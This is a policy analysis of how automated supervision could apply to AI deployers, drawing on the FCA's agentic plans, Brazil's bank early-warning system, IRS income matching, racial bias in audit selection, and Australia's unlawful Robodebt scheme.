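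Mills describes five roles that a person can have when working with AI. An operator uses the AI as a tool, and a collaborator plans and acts alongside it. A consultant lets the AI compare options and make recommendations, but makes the decision personally. An approver authorises actions that the AI has prepared, and an observer only monitors what it does within agreed limits. Mills wants the FCA to go as far as the approver role and no further. A supervisor would still decide whether to intervene or take enforcement action.

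Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) warn in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that people whose role is to approve an AI's decisions may stop exercising independent judgement and simply accept the AI's suggestions. Their warning concerns regulated firms, but a supervisor with hundreds of prepared actions to approve each week would face the same temptation.

The proposal also covers problems that no single firm can detect. Suppose that 50 lenders use the same AI model and an update makes it slightly more likely to reject applicants with irregular incomes. Each lender might see only a small change in its figures and ignore it. A supervisor with data from all 50 could notice that the changes began in the same week. Mills argues that current supervision, which examines firms one at a time, may miss such patterns until many consumers have suffered.

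To find them, the FCA would need timely, structured data from firms on how their customers fare. Mills expects that larger firms can provide this sooner, while smaller ones may need simpler interfaces, more time or a different approach. The firms that are most expensive to supervise relative to their size may therefore be the last to benefit. Mills also asks the FCA to decide how serious a problem must be before it acts, because closer monitoring could otherwise discourage reasonable risk-taking.

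In the FCA's announcement, its chair Ashley Alder welcomed the report and said its recommendations build on work already under way, but did not commit the regulator to this one. By October the FCA had gone further, with plans to become an "agentic regulator" that automates more supervision and intervenes faster, according to Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision*. Chief executive Nikhil Rathi was more cautious in a draft speech for 22 October. According to EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* (2026), he said agents could help staff review cases and spot gaps in intelligence, while specialists would keep the difficult judgements.

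### Brazil's early-warning system

The Central Bank of Brazil inspects each financial institution every one to three years, depending on its importance to the financial system. Since the end of 2010 it has also used software to monitor institutions between inspections. Degryse and colleagues, including Van Doornik, who works at the central bank, used confidential records from this system to study what happened after supervisors followed up its warnings.

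The software compares an institution's figures with its past figures, with those of similar institutions, and with other figures the institution has reported. The central bank keeps the exact rules secret, but Degryse and colleagues give hypothetical examples. The software might issue a warning if a bank's capital has dropped sharply over several months, even though it remains above the legal minimum. It might also issue one if a bank's profits have fallen while those of similar banks in the region have not, or if the deposits its branches report do not add up to the total the parent bank reports.

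A warning goes first to analysts in a monitoring unit, who look into the problem and formally notify the relevant supervisors. The supervisors then collect more information and decide on a response, which can range from an exchange of emails to a visit. The study calls the resulting supervisory action a "SupTech event". These events are confidential, carry no fine and do not explicitly require a bank to raise more capital. Half of the cases were resolved within 25 days, although a few long ones raised the average to about 50.

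The study covers 1,285 banks and other institutions that lend to companies. Between 2010 and 2022, 204 of them had at least one event. Of these, 174 had one, 25 had two, and five had three or more. That makes at least 239 events in about 12 years, or roughly 20 a year, so experienced staff could give each one individual attention, which would not be possible with the 6,700 flags in the earlier example.

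Degryse and colleagues count the cases that supervisors took up but do not report how many warnings the analysts dismissed, so their figures give no false positive rate for the software. The figures also do not show what the system costs to run.

### How the study measured the effect

A simple comparison of banks before and after an event would be misleading, because a recession might have raised bad loans everywhere at the same time. The study therefore uses a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change at unaffected banks from the change at affected ones:

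**effect = (affected after − affected before) − (unaffected after − unaffected before)**

Suppose that bad loans rise from 4.0% to 5.3% of assets at the affected banks, and from 4.0% to 4.5% at the others. The estimated effect is 1.3 − 0.5 = 0.8 percentage points. The study does this for all the banks at once with a regression:

**y = β × Post + δX + bank effect + month effect + error**

*y* is an outcome such as a bank's bad loans as a share of its assets. *Post* equals 1 for an affected bank in the 24 months after its first event, and 0 otherwise. *X* stands for characteristics such as the bank's size and capital. The bank effect controls for lasting differences between banks, and the month effect controls for shocks common to all banks. β is the estimated effect of the event.

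The method assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend if the central bank had not intervened. This is a demanding assumption for an early-warning system because the system is meant to find banks that are about to get into trouble, and bad loans might have risen at those banks anyway.

Degryse and colleagues tested the assumption in several ways. They found no significant difference in trends during the nine months before the events. The rise in reported bad loans also appeared when they compared affected banks with similar unaffected ones, but not when they assigned the events to random earlier dates.

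The most persuasive check uses companies that borrowed from more than one bank. After an event, the affected bank lowered its ratings of its riskiest borrowers, bringing them closer to the ratings other banks had already given the same companies. This suggests that the bank had been underestimating its risks and began to report them more accurately. The tests do not completely rule out a real deterioration that began around the time of the warning.

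### What changed at the banks and their borrowers

After an event, affected banks reported about 20% more bad loans. The main estimate is an increase of 0.8 percentage points, the figure used in the example, compared with an average of about 4% of assets. The banks also set aside about 20% more money for expected losses. The main estimates show no significant change in their capital, profits or total lending, although one of the additional tests found a small fall in profits.

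Degryse and colleagues then used Brazil's credit register, which records nearly all company loans above a low threshold. Since many companies borrow from several banks, the researchers could compare loans to the same company in the same quarter from an affected bank and an unaffected one. If the company wanted to borrow less, its borrowing from both banks should fall, so a fall at only the affected bank suggests that the bank decided to lend less.

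| Outcome after an event | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Bad loans reported by the bank | About 20% higher |
| Money set aside for losses | About 20% higher |
| Credit to the average company | No significant change |
| Credit to companies behind on payments | 3–5% lower |
| Interest rates for those companies | About 10% higher |
| Length of loans to those companies | About 15% shorter |
| Jobs and revenue at those companies | About 1% lower |
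| Bad loans reported by other banks in the same municipality | 12% higher |
| Money set aside by those other banks | 10% higher |

The study's introduction gives the cut in credit to weak borrowers as 5%, but its five versions of the calculation give reductions of between 2.1% and 4.4%, and the one with the strictest controls gives 2.6%. Studies of on-site inspections elsewhere, which Degryse and colleagues cite for comparison, found that inspected banks cut credit to unproductive companies by 20% and 60%. A remote warning has a smaller effect and is far less intrusive than a visit in which officials go through the loan files.

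The effects also faded, and after about 15 to 18 months neither the change in reported bad loans nor the cut in credit was statistically detectable. An authority that relied on such warnings would have to keep monitoring the same firms.

### Why banks responded to a warning without a fine

Degryse and colleagues attribute the results to moral suasion, in which contact with supervisors teaches a bank what they expect and makes it think they can see more than it had assumed. Lending became more cautious even though few of the events concerned lending and supervisors did not order banks to cut credit. The results held when the study excluded the events about lending.

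Cases about rule breaches raised reported bad loans by 1.0 percentage point, while cases about inconsistent reporting had no significant effect. The estimated rise was 0.8 points when experienced teams handled the case and zero when less experienced teams did. If that difference is real, an authority could not get the same results by adding software and hiring a few junior staff to send warnings.

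The estimated effect was also larger for distant banks, which the study defines as those in cities without a regional office of the central bank. It was 0.8 points for distant banks and 0.4 for nearby ones. A warning may have persuaded distant banks that their location did not protect them from scrutiny. This evidence is weaker, however, because the estimate for nearby banks is so imprecise that the true effect on them could be just as large.

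Other banks in the same municipality also reported more bad loans, although supervisors had not contacted them. Since the events were confidential, word may have spread informally among local bankers. If so, one warning can improve reporting at several firms, and counting only the firms contacted will understate its value.

A mistaken warning does the bank relatively little harm, because the bank can explain itself in private before any penalty. Its weaker borrowers may fare worse. If the warning makes a sound bank more cautious, companies behind on their payments may get less credit and pay more for it, and nobody will ask for their explanation. Mistakenly flagging an AI deployer could similarly affect outsiders. For example, a clinic might drop a useful diagnostic tool after a regulator's inquiry, even if the tool turned out to comply.

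### Applying the Brazilian checks to AI

Brazil's software depends on reports that institutions must file monthly or quarterly. Each of the three comparisons it makes could have an equivalent for the six-person company that sells CV-screening software.

| Comparison | At a bank | At the CV-screening company |
|---|---|---|
| With its own past | Capital drops sharply over several months | The share of women who pass the screening drops after an update |
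| With similar firms | Profits fall while those of similar banks do not | The tool rejects far more older applicants than rival tools do for similar jobs |
| With its other figures | Branch deposits do not add up to the parent bank's total | Monthly applicant numbers do not add up to the total in the annual bias audit |

The AI Act does not require the company to file such figures regularly. A regulator would first have to define them, which would be difficult. Accounting rules tell banks how to classify a bad loan, but auditors in New York could not agree on which groups to include in an impact ratio. The software would also need at least a year or two of returns before it could detect an unusual month.

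Regular returns would move much of the work of monitoring to the firms. If each of the 100,000 deployers in the earlier example spent five hours on a return every quarter, together they would spend two million hours a year, or nearly 1,200 staff-years. That is about half the time the authority would need to inspect each one for 40 hours. Returns cost financial firms money too. The FCA has stopped collecting outdated returns, which affects more than 90% of the firms it regulates, and it estimates the saving at £16 million a year.

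An authority could reduce the burden by asking for returns only on high-risk uses such as hiring, and by collecting them from the tools' vendors. But a vendor cannot report how much weight an employer gives to the tool's scores. There are also risks that no one filling in a return could see. Reed and colleagues point out that a risk can arise from the way different suppliers' components interact, and may appear only once a customer starts using the system.

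### Licences and registers

Licensing gives a regulator a list of firms and the power to revoke their licences. The FCA cancelled the authorisations of more than 1,500 firms in 2024, over three times as many as in 2021. Brazil's warnings carried no penalty, but they came from an authority that licenses banks and will inspect them again. A small AI company that has never dealt with its regulator, and doesn't expect to hear from it again, may take an informal warning less seriously.

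Some AI deployers already have a financial licence. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that the FCA has detected failings in how more than 200 financial companies use AI, and that lawyers expect it to take action. More technology companies could soon need a licence. Companies whose AI agents arrange loans, make payments or take investment decisions for consumers could come under financial regulation, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026). The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published in November, sets out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms.

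For these companies, an AI regulator could work through the financial supervisor instead of building a new reporting system. The CV-screening company has no such supervisor. Requiring every AI deployer to get a licence would put hundreds of thousands of firms through an approval process, including many whose use of AI poses little risk.

Registration is a cheaper alternative, since a firm only has to enter its details, without waiting for approval. From December 2027 the EU's database of AI systems must list hiring tools, even those that their makers consider low-risk. An authority could then copy the FCA's approach to unauthorised firms by using software to search the web for hiring tools on sale in the EU and look each one up in the database. A missing entry would be much stronger evidence of a breach than a missing audit in New York, because a company could not excuse it by saying it had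 judged its own tool low-risk.

This search would still produce false flags, particularly at first, because the Act exempts older systems. It would find unregistered products rather than biased ones, and it would miss the private employers who use them. Companies also write their own database entries, and an AI regulator would have no second source for checking most of them. Brazil's central bank, by contrast, can compare one bank's rating of a borrower with another's.

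## Tax enforcement by matching records

Tax authorities can check what people report against a second source, which an AI regulator would lack. In the United States, employers, banks and other payers tell the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) how much they paid each person. The agency's Automated Underreporter programme compares these reports with people's tax returns, and the IRS asks taxpayers about the differences. The IRS began matching records in the early 1960s, when it picked a letter of the alphabet at random and checked the paper files under that letter. It received 4.47 billion reports in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Data Book, 2025* (2026).

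### From payment report to tax notice

Suppose a designer earns a salary, makes $3,000 from a freelance client and receives $400 in bank interest, but puts only the salary on her tax return. Her employer and her client must report what they paid her to the IRS by 31 January, and her bank usually by 31 March. Each report includes her name and Social Security number, and the IRS checks that the two match.

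GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, explained in December 2020 that the IRS waits until late August or early September to run the comparison. By then most late and corrected reports have arrived, which reduces false discrepancies. The IRS usually runs the software again in January and April to cover people who filed later. The programme used only 27 of the 50 kinds of report that concern individuals. The IRS leaves out reports that are rare, that are missing from its main database, or whose figures do not clearly match a line on the tax return.

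The software adds up each person's discrepancies and drops cases that would yield too little tax, as Guttman and Shropshire describe in *Improving the Efficiency and Effectiveness of the AUR Program* (2016). The IRS keeps the threshold secret. It picks cases mainly by the amount of tax at stake but includes some smaller ones so that no type of income is completely safe to hide. An examiner then opens the designer's return to see whether the missing $3,400 appears on another line. In fiscal year 2009, the IRS closed 18.4% of cases without contacting the taxpayer.

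If the examiner cannot find the income, the IRS sends a CP2000 notice, which lists the discrepancies and proposes a new tax figure. The notice is not yet a bill. The first ones go out about 13 months after people file, and the next step depends on the reply:

- If the designer agrees, she signs the notice and pays.
- If she disagrees, she sends an explanation and any evidence. The examiner decides whether it is reasonable but has no power to audit her, and may refer doubtful cases for an audit by mail. She can take a rejection to the IRS's independent appeals office.
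- If she does not reply, the IRS usually issues a formal notice of deficiency. She then has 90 days to petition the US Tax Court. If she does nothing, the IRS records the tax as owed and can start collecting it.

The timing of the reports determines how early the IRS can act. The IRS used to pay most refunds before it received employers' wage reports. Congress then moved the deadline for those reports up to 31 January, and GAO credits the change with helping to stop at least $1.8 billion in invalid refunds.

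### Three hours of work per case

In fiscal year 2025 the programme closed 987,460 cases in which it had sent a notice. It assessed $5.9 billion in extra tax and interest, or about $6,000 per case, and used 1,428 staff-years. At 2,080 hours per staff-year, each case took about three hours, close to the four hours per flag assumed in the earlier example of 100,000 deployers. The IRS does not publish a cost per case, but if a staff-year costs $100,000, the labour for each case costs about $145. The IRS closed about half as many traditional audits that year (497,621), according to its *Compliance presence* page.

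| Year | Cases closed | Extra tax assessed | Tax per case | Staff-years | Hours per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 4.3 million | $7.2 billion | $1,669 | 2,255 | 1.1 |
| 2015 | 3.7 million | $6.3 billion | $1,705 | 1,739 | 1.0 |
| 2019 | about 2 million | $6.7 billion | about $3,350 | not published with the other figures | – |
| 2025 | 1.0 million | $5.9 billion | $5,973 | 1,428 | 3.0 |

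The rows are not fully comparable, because the 2025 amount includes interest and the 2025 count covers only cases with a notice. Even so, the IRS now appears to pursue far fewer but larger cases than it did. Over the same period, the number of reports it receives grew. Guttman and Shropshire put that number at about 2.6 billion in fiscal year 2015, a little over half the 2025 total.

Most discrepancies never reach an examiner. GAO reports that for tax year 2018 the software found 22.3 million cases with discrepancies, and the IRS selected 2.9 million of them, or 13%, for review. Reviewing the other 19.4 million at three hours each would have taken about 28,000 staff-years. By January 2026 the IRS had 17,517 employees in all its examination and collection work, according to Taxgirl's *IRS Enforcement Revenue Fell To $93.8 Billion In 2025* (2026). Many of the unselected cases are small and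 might take less time, but better matching software alone would not let the agency work through them.

The IRS also collects less tax than it assesses. Taxgirl, using figures from the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, puts the programme's revenue at $3.9 billion in fiscal year 2025. This is less than the $5.9 billion assessed partly because people often pay in a later year and partly because some do not pay.

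For tax year 2007, the IRS sent about 29,000 "soft notices", a cheaper kind of letter that pointed out a possible error and asked people to correct it but did not require a reply. Guttman and Shropshire report that about 30% of recipients filed an amended return. In a comparison group that received the standard CP2000, more than twice that share responded. The soft notices raised a little over $1 million, or roughly $35 each, far less than the standard ones. Taxpayers may have less reason than Brazil's licensed banks to heed a warning that carries no penalty.

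### How often the notices are wrong

Guttman and Shropshire wrote in 2016 that the IRS did not publish the share of cases that ended with no extra tax. Older estimates differ widely. For tax year 1987, GAO found that about half of the 6.2 million cases the IRS pursued produced no additional tax. TIGTA later took a random sample of notices that one IRS division had sent in fiscal year 2007, and reported in *Most Automated Underreporter Program Notices Are Correct* (2008) that 7 of the 138 sampled taxpayers (5.1%) had received an inaccurate notice. Because the sample was small, the true rate could plausibly have been from about 2.5% to 10%.

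Some tax practitioners reported a higher error rate of one notice in five. That figure is anecdotal, and a person who receives a wrong notice may still owe a different amount. If the 5% rate still applied, nearly 50,000 of the 987,460 cases closed in 2025 would have involved an inaccurate notice. At one in five, nearly 200,000 would have.

Even the higher rate compares well with the earlier example of AI monitoring, where 73% of flags were false. The two records describe the same payment in the same tax year, whereas Australia's Robodebt scheme used annual tax data to judge fortnightly benefit claims. A person also screens each selected case before the notice goes out. The 22.3 million unscreened discrepancies probably included many more false ones.

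A false discrepancy can arise when a payer sends the wrong figure and corrects it after the person has filed, or when a parent's Social Security number is on a child's bank account. Brokers may also report the proceeds of a share sale without the purchase price, so a sale at a loss looks like unreported income. In such cases the IRS can ask for the missing fact before it proposes any tax.

### What a mistaken notice costs its recipient

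A mistaken notice can cost more to contest than to pay. If the IRS wrongly asks the designer for $250 and her accountant would charge $300 to respond, she saves money by paying. Guttman and Shropshire report that tax preparers often give this advice when the sums are small. When the taxpayer pays, the IRS records the case as successful, so counting disputes or cases closed without extra tax would understate the errors.

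Many recipients don't understand what the notice requires them to do. Some call the IRS, which costs the agency about $25 per call, and others ignore the letter. The soft-notice pilot suggests that most people answer a CP2000, but the IRS does not appear to publish a current figure for those who don't. The procedure treats people who don't reply the same way whether they are silent because the notice is right, because it went to an old address, or because it was too hard to follow.

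The Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS, has criticised the agency for inferring too much when taxpayers do not reply. Its main examples come from programmes other than record matching. In a report on audits by mail, it described a system that handles a case from creation to closure without an examiner if the taxpayer never replies (Taxpayer Advocate Service, 2021). It also studied legitimate taxpayers who did not receive refunds they were owed for 2020 because they had not answered a letter asking them to verify their identity (Taxpayer Advocate Service, 2024).

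Clearer letters would help. The National Taxpayer Advocate's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025) notes that a late-2025 law requires the IRS to write clearer "math error" notices. The IRS sends these when it corrects a sum or an invalid claim on a return, and it sent about 1.4 million in fiscal year 2025.

When people seem not to have filed, the IRS can construct a tax return for them from payers' reports. This return counts their income but not the tax credits they might have claimed, so it can overstate what they owe. In fiscal year 2025, this method produced $2.9 billion in assessments from about 162,000 cases, with only 106 staff-years of work. The records used to identify non-filers can also be out of date. TIGTA (2026) found that in one initiative the IRS sent first notices to 4,748 people who had already filed but whose returns it had delayed processing.

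### Misreporting where no one else reports

Matching works only for income that someone else reports. The IRS measures the result with the net misreporting percentage:

**net misreporting percentage = net amount misreported / amount that people should have reported**

Employers report wages to the IRS and withhold tax from them. The misreporting rate for wages was 1% in 2014–2016, according to the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *IRS Estimates a $625 Billion Tax Gap*. The rate for sole proprietors' nonfarm income is about 55%, according to the training company MY-CPE's summary of the latest projections, *What's Driving the IRS Tax Gap in 2022*. Customers of a sole proprietor, such as a plumber, generally do not tell the IRS what they paid.

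The IRS projected that individuals under-reported their income tax by $381 billion in 2022. Income with little or no third-party reporting accounted for $179 billion of that, or 47%, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *IRS Estimates a $606 Billion Tax Gap for 2022*. The IRS based its projections largely on audits of returns from 2014 to 2016.

The gap between 1% and 55% reflects more than the effect of reporting. Employers also withhold tax from wages, and people who choose self-employment may differ from employees in other ways. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Henrik Kleven and colleagues, 2011) provides stronger evidence from an experiment conducted with the Danish tax authority on a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. The authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the other half. The next year, it sent letters threatening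 an audit to randomly chosen taxpayers in both groups.

The audits found that people had hidden roughly 40% of the income that only they reported, but well under 1% of the income that third parties reported. The difference was large even among people who had both kinds, so it cannot be explained only by honest people taking salaried jobs. Earlier audits and threatening letters made people declare more self-reported income but had no effect on third-party-reported income, because people already declared almost all of it. The experiment randomised audits, not third-party reporting, so it does not prove how people would respond if a government began to require third-party reports on a new kind of income.

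An employer's report is credible partly because the employer and the employee have different interests. The employee would pay less tax if the employer left out some wages, but the employer would lose its deduction for those wages. Payers also face penalties for missing or incorrect reports. GAO found that the IRS penalised about 6,000 payers a total of $448 million for tax year 2016 and later cancelled $67 million of it.

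Payers bear much of the cost of this system. If each of the 4.47 billion reports cost only ten cents to prepare, the total would be nearly $450 million, about three times the programme's estimated labour cost. This comparison overstates the cost of matching itself, because the reports also help people fill in their returns and help the IRS find people who have not filed.

### Evasion moves to costs

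When a tax authority finds that a business has underreported its revenue, the business can offset the correction by reporting higher costs. Paul Carrillo, Dina Pomeranz and Monica Singhal documented this in Ecuador in *Dodging the Taxman* (2017). The country's tax authority had compared companies' returns with third-party records and notified companies whose reported revenue was too low. Companies that amended their returns reported more revenue, and they tended to match the authority's estimate when the notice included it. But they also reported 96 cents of extra costs for every extra dollar of revenue.

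Suppose a company reports $100,000 of revenue and $90,000 of costs, but the tax authority has records of $150,000 in revenue. At a 25% tax rate, correcting the revenue alone would raise the company's tax from $2,500 to $15,000. If the company also reports another $48,000 of costs, its tax would rise only to $3,000.

| | Original return | Revenue corrected | Revenue and costs changed |
|---|---|---|---|
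| Revenue | $100,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Costs | $90,000 | $90,000 | $138,000 |
| Profit | $10,000 | $60,000 | $12,000 |
| Tax at 25% | $2,500 | $15,000 | $3,000 |

Some of the added costs may have been real, since a company that hides a sale may also hide what it spent on it. The authority could not easily tell which costs were real, because it had no matching record for many of them. It measured success by the number of companies that corrected their revenue, which would have made the notices look far more effective than they were.

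American evidence supports the same conclusion but is more mixed. A study by Joel Slemrod and colleagues (2017), which GAO summarises, found that when card companies began to report the payments that small businesses received, many of the businesses studied reported higher receipts and offset them with higher expenses. More reporting can still help, because implausible expenses may give an auditor somewhere to start.

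### Why the IRS audited Black taxpayers more often

The Automated Underreporter programme starts from a specific discrepancy, but for many audits the IRS uses software to predict which returns contain errors. The choice of what to predict affects who gets audited. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, first released in 2023, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025) found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although the agency does not ask about race or use it in selection.

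The researchers had data on about 780,000 audits of returns for tax year 2014. Stanford HAI's *IRS Disproportionately Audits Black Taxpayers* explains that they used names and neighbourhoods to estimate the probability that each taxpayer was Black, and tested the method on North Carolina voter records, which included race. The range from 2.9 to 4.7 reflects the uncertainty in estimating race without observing it.

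Much of the disparity came from audits of people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment for low-income workers. Black taxpayers made 21% of these claims but received 43% of the audits, according to The Washington Times (2023), so the IRS audited Black claimants at about 2.8 times the rate of other claimants. Poverty alone could not explain the gap, because everyone in this comparison had claimed the same credit.

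The selection rule offers a better explanation. An audit that finds nothing to correct is a "no-change" audit, and an agency that wants few of them will choose the returns most likely to contain any error. An agency that wants to recover the most tax will also consider the size of the error:

| | Chance of an error | Average error, if there is one | Expected recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return A | 80% | $1,000 | $800 |
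| Return B | 40% | $5,000 | $2,000 |

Elzayn and colleagues simulated different rules for choosing which returns to audit, using returns that the IRS had audited at random and whose errors were therefore known. Rules that aimed for a low no-change rate (the share of audits that find nothing to correct) increased audits of Black claimants, while a rule that aimed to find the most under-reported tax did not. People on lower incomes have less opportunity to hide large sums, and a larger share of them are Black.

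The IRS also added to the disparity by concentrating on mistaken claims for credits rather than on all under-reported tax, and by limiting audits of more complex returns, such as those with business income. Complex returns take more time and skill to audit, so a shortage of experienced auditors can lead an agency to choose simpler cases even if they recover less.

The no-change rate is one minus precision. An AI regulator that tuned its software for precision alone could make the same mistake by concentrating on small firms with obvious paperwork errors and missing less certain but more harmful breaches elsewhere.

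People selected for an audit can wait months for money they need. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits* warns that the IRS often freezes refunds during these audits and that eligible people can lose the credit if they cannot manage the process.

Then IRS Commissioner Daniel Werfel told the Senate Finance Committee in May 2023 that the agency's initial research supported the finding. In September 2023 he announced a substantial cut in mail audits focused on certain credits, including this one, and changes to how the IRS selected those returns. Audits of people with incomes up to $400,000 have since declined for other reasons too. Taxgirl reports that the IRS started about 264,000 of them in fiscal year 2025, down from 329,000 a year earlier, as it lost staff. The decline means fewer people are affected, but it does not show that Black taxpayers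 are now audited at the same rate as others.

### AI and the choice of audits

The IRS is using AI more as its workforce shrinks. Its chief executive, Frank Bisignano, writes in the *Data Book* that AI and advanced analytics now identify high-risk cases more accurately and efficiently than before. The published results of one programme do not support that claim.

The IRS used AI to vet 282,884 tax year 2021 returns from partnerships with more than $10 million in assets, and selected 82 for audit. CFO Brew's *IRS examines a tiny percentage of large partnership tax returns* (2026) reports that the IRS had closed 36 of these audits, requesting no changes in 33 (92%), and that 43 were still open. Auditors may finish the simplest cases first, so the final no-change rate could be lower. But even if all 43 open audits led to changes, about 42% of the 79 would still end in no change.

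A no-change result does not prove that a partnership paid the right tax, because its affairs may be too complicated for the auditors to untangle. It also does not show whether the model selected the wrong partnership or the IRS lacked the staff to follow up on a good selection. Taxgirl reports that the agency started 1,589 partnership audits in fiscal year 2025, down from 6,709 two years earlier.

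TIGTA had already raised concerns about the IRS's AI selection models in May 2025, after many of the audits they prompted ended in no change. According to the tax blog Don't Mess With Taxes, the IRS agreed to all three of TIGTA's recommendations and said it already combined several models where appropriate. It added that progress would depend on staffing.

These models have a harder task than the matching software, which finds a missing wage payment by comparing two figures for the same wages. A large partnership's return may look unusual because of tax evasion, an unusual business or a legal tax arrangement, and often no outside record shows which.

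### Who could report on AI deployers

For AI deployers, model and compute providers could play part of the bank's role, since they know who their customers are. Buyers could play the employer's role, since a shop that buys CV-screening software knows who sold it and what it is for. A regulator could check shops against suppliers' customer lists, as in the New York example, and check suppliers against shops' reports. If each shop had to report its supplier's company registration number, software could find suppliers that several shops had named but that were missing from the EU's database.

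Matching would work best on a number that both the supplier and the deployer record. Suppose the supplier reports scoring 4,000 applicants for a shop whose bias audit covers 1,500. The difference is as specific as a wage payment missing from a tax return, and the shop can use its records to explain it. Some discrepancies would be innocent, for example if the two firms used different reporting periods or the supplier counted repeat applications separately. The regulator would need to define the count and wait for corrections before writing to anyone.

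The shop and its supplier have less reason than an employer and employee to contradict each other. Both may prefer to stay off the register, and a supplier risks losing customers if it reports them. Lawmakers could discourage this by penalizing missing reports, as the IRS does, or by making suppliers share responsibility for customers they fail to report. Payment companies would be a more independent source of sales records, but a card payment record doesn't show what the software does.

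Even then, a shop could correct the number of applicants it reports and still claim that its manager ignores the scores, just as companies in Ecuador corrected their reported revenue and raised their reported costs.

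## Robodebt and other automated accusations

Robodebt was an Australian scheme that ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and used tax records to reclaim welfare payments from people whom the government suspected of hiding earnings. Like the American tax programme, it compared employers' reports with what individuals had declared. But the two sets of figures covered different periods, and the government turned unexplained differences into debts. Officials made related mistakes with unemployment benefits in Michigan and childcare benefits in the Netherlands. An authority that monitors small AI deployers could repeat these mistakes if it treated flags as proof.

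### How averaging created debts

Australian income support depends on a person's earnings in each fortnight, and recipients had to report those earnings. The tax office held only the total each employer had paid over a longer period. Robodebt's software divided that total evenly among the fortnights in the period. If the average was higher than the income a person had reported, the software treated the difference as undeclared earnings. Employers could limit the error from averaging by giving the exact dates of a job, but they only had to give the financial year.

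Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 between July and December, or A$2,000 a fortnight, and then loses her job. From January to June she claims a benefit and truthfully reports no income. If her employer's record covers the whole year, averaging assigns her A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights. In this simplified version of the real rules, the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

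| | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight, July–December | A$2,000 | A$1,000 |
| Income per fortnight, January–June | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight, January–June | A$500 | A$50 |
| Alleged overpayment over 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,850 |

With the scheme's 10% penalty, she would owe A$6,435 despite having reported everything correctly. Her annual income is A$26,000 in both columns, so checking the total would not reveal the mistake. According to an article on Austaxpolicy, students were especially exposed to this error because the Australian tax year starts in July and the academic year does not.

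The government had matched tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt. The Royal Commission into the scheme described the older procedure in an overview reprinted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). Each year, staff picked the 20,000 or so files with the largest discrepancies, contacted the recipients and, if necessary, asked employers for details. They used averaging only in limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement. Robodebt was meant to cover 866,857 discrepancies from its first three years of data with as little staff time as possible. By late 2016 it was sending 20,000 letters a week, about the number of files staff had previously reviewed in a year.

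### Silence as proof

The letters shifted the burden of proof from officials, who had previously needed evidence that a debt existed, to recipients, who now had to show that it did not. Each letter gave the tax office's figure and a deadline for confirming or correcting it online. If the recipient did not reply or sent too little evidence, the system averaged the figure and calculated a debt.

Many people could not produce the evidence, and some of their former employers had closed. People were asked about earnings from as long as five years earlier, while the department advised them on its website to keep payslips for six months. Staff who designed the letters left out the compliance team's telephone number to make people respond online. People who replied and confirmed a correct annual total could still receive a debt calculated by averaging that total.

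The department had reason to expect this, because only about 40% of people had made contact in its 2015 pilots. By 27 January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those the online system had processed.

Over the life of the scheme, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). That is about A$4,100 each. It collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, partly by using debt collectors, taking tax refunds and reducing later benefits.

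These figures do not give a false positive rate, because some of the people may have been overpaid. Averaging could not establish whether they had been, or by how much.

### The Amato case and the cost of repayment

Deanna Amato learned of her debt in January 2019, when the government took her whole tax refund of A$1,709.87. According to Victoria Legal Aid's *'I hope everyone gets the opportunity for justice'* (2019), officials had sent eight letters to an address she had left and had never spoken to her. She had no duty to update her address because she no longer received benefits. The government claimed she owed A$2,754. After she sued, it recalculated the debt as A$1.48, according to a news report reprinted in the AI Incident Database.

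In November 2019 the government conceded the case. The court's orders, which both sides had agreed to, stated that there was "no probative material" to show that the average matched her actual income. The government also accepted that the penalty and the seizure of her refund were unlawful, The Canberra Times reported.

The government could have stopped Robodebt much earlier. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that income averaging might conflict with social security law. By the end of May 2017, the tribunal that heard benefit appeals had rejected averaging in about 29 decisions. The government neither changed the scheme to follow these decisions nor appealed to a court that could have settled the question. A successful appeal therefore helped only the person who brought it, and the software kept applying the same rule to everyone else.

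Outside scrutiny also failed. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded in April 2017 that the system complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation, and that another had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the original proposal for Cabinet. It cleared the other four people it investigated of corrupt conduct.

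The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in its July report. Its 57 recommendations include a clear route to review for anyone affected by an automated decision, plain-language explanations, and publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. The commission also recommended that officials stop collecting a debt while someone disputes it, unless a law expressly allows them to continue.

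The government promised to refund the A$751 million and paid another A$112 million under a 2021 settlement. Documents that the Royal Commission made public led to a new claim that officials had knowingly or recklessly acted unlawfully. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more: A$475 million for compensation, A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration. The Federal Court of Australia approved the agreement in June 2026 (*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, 2026).

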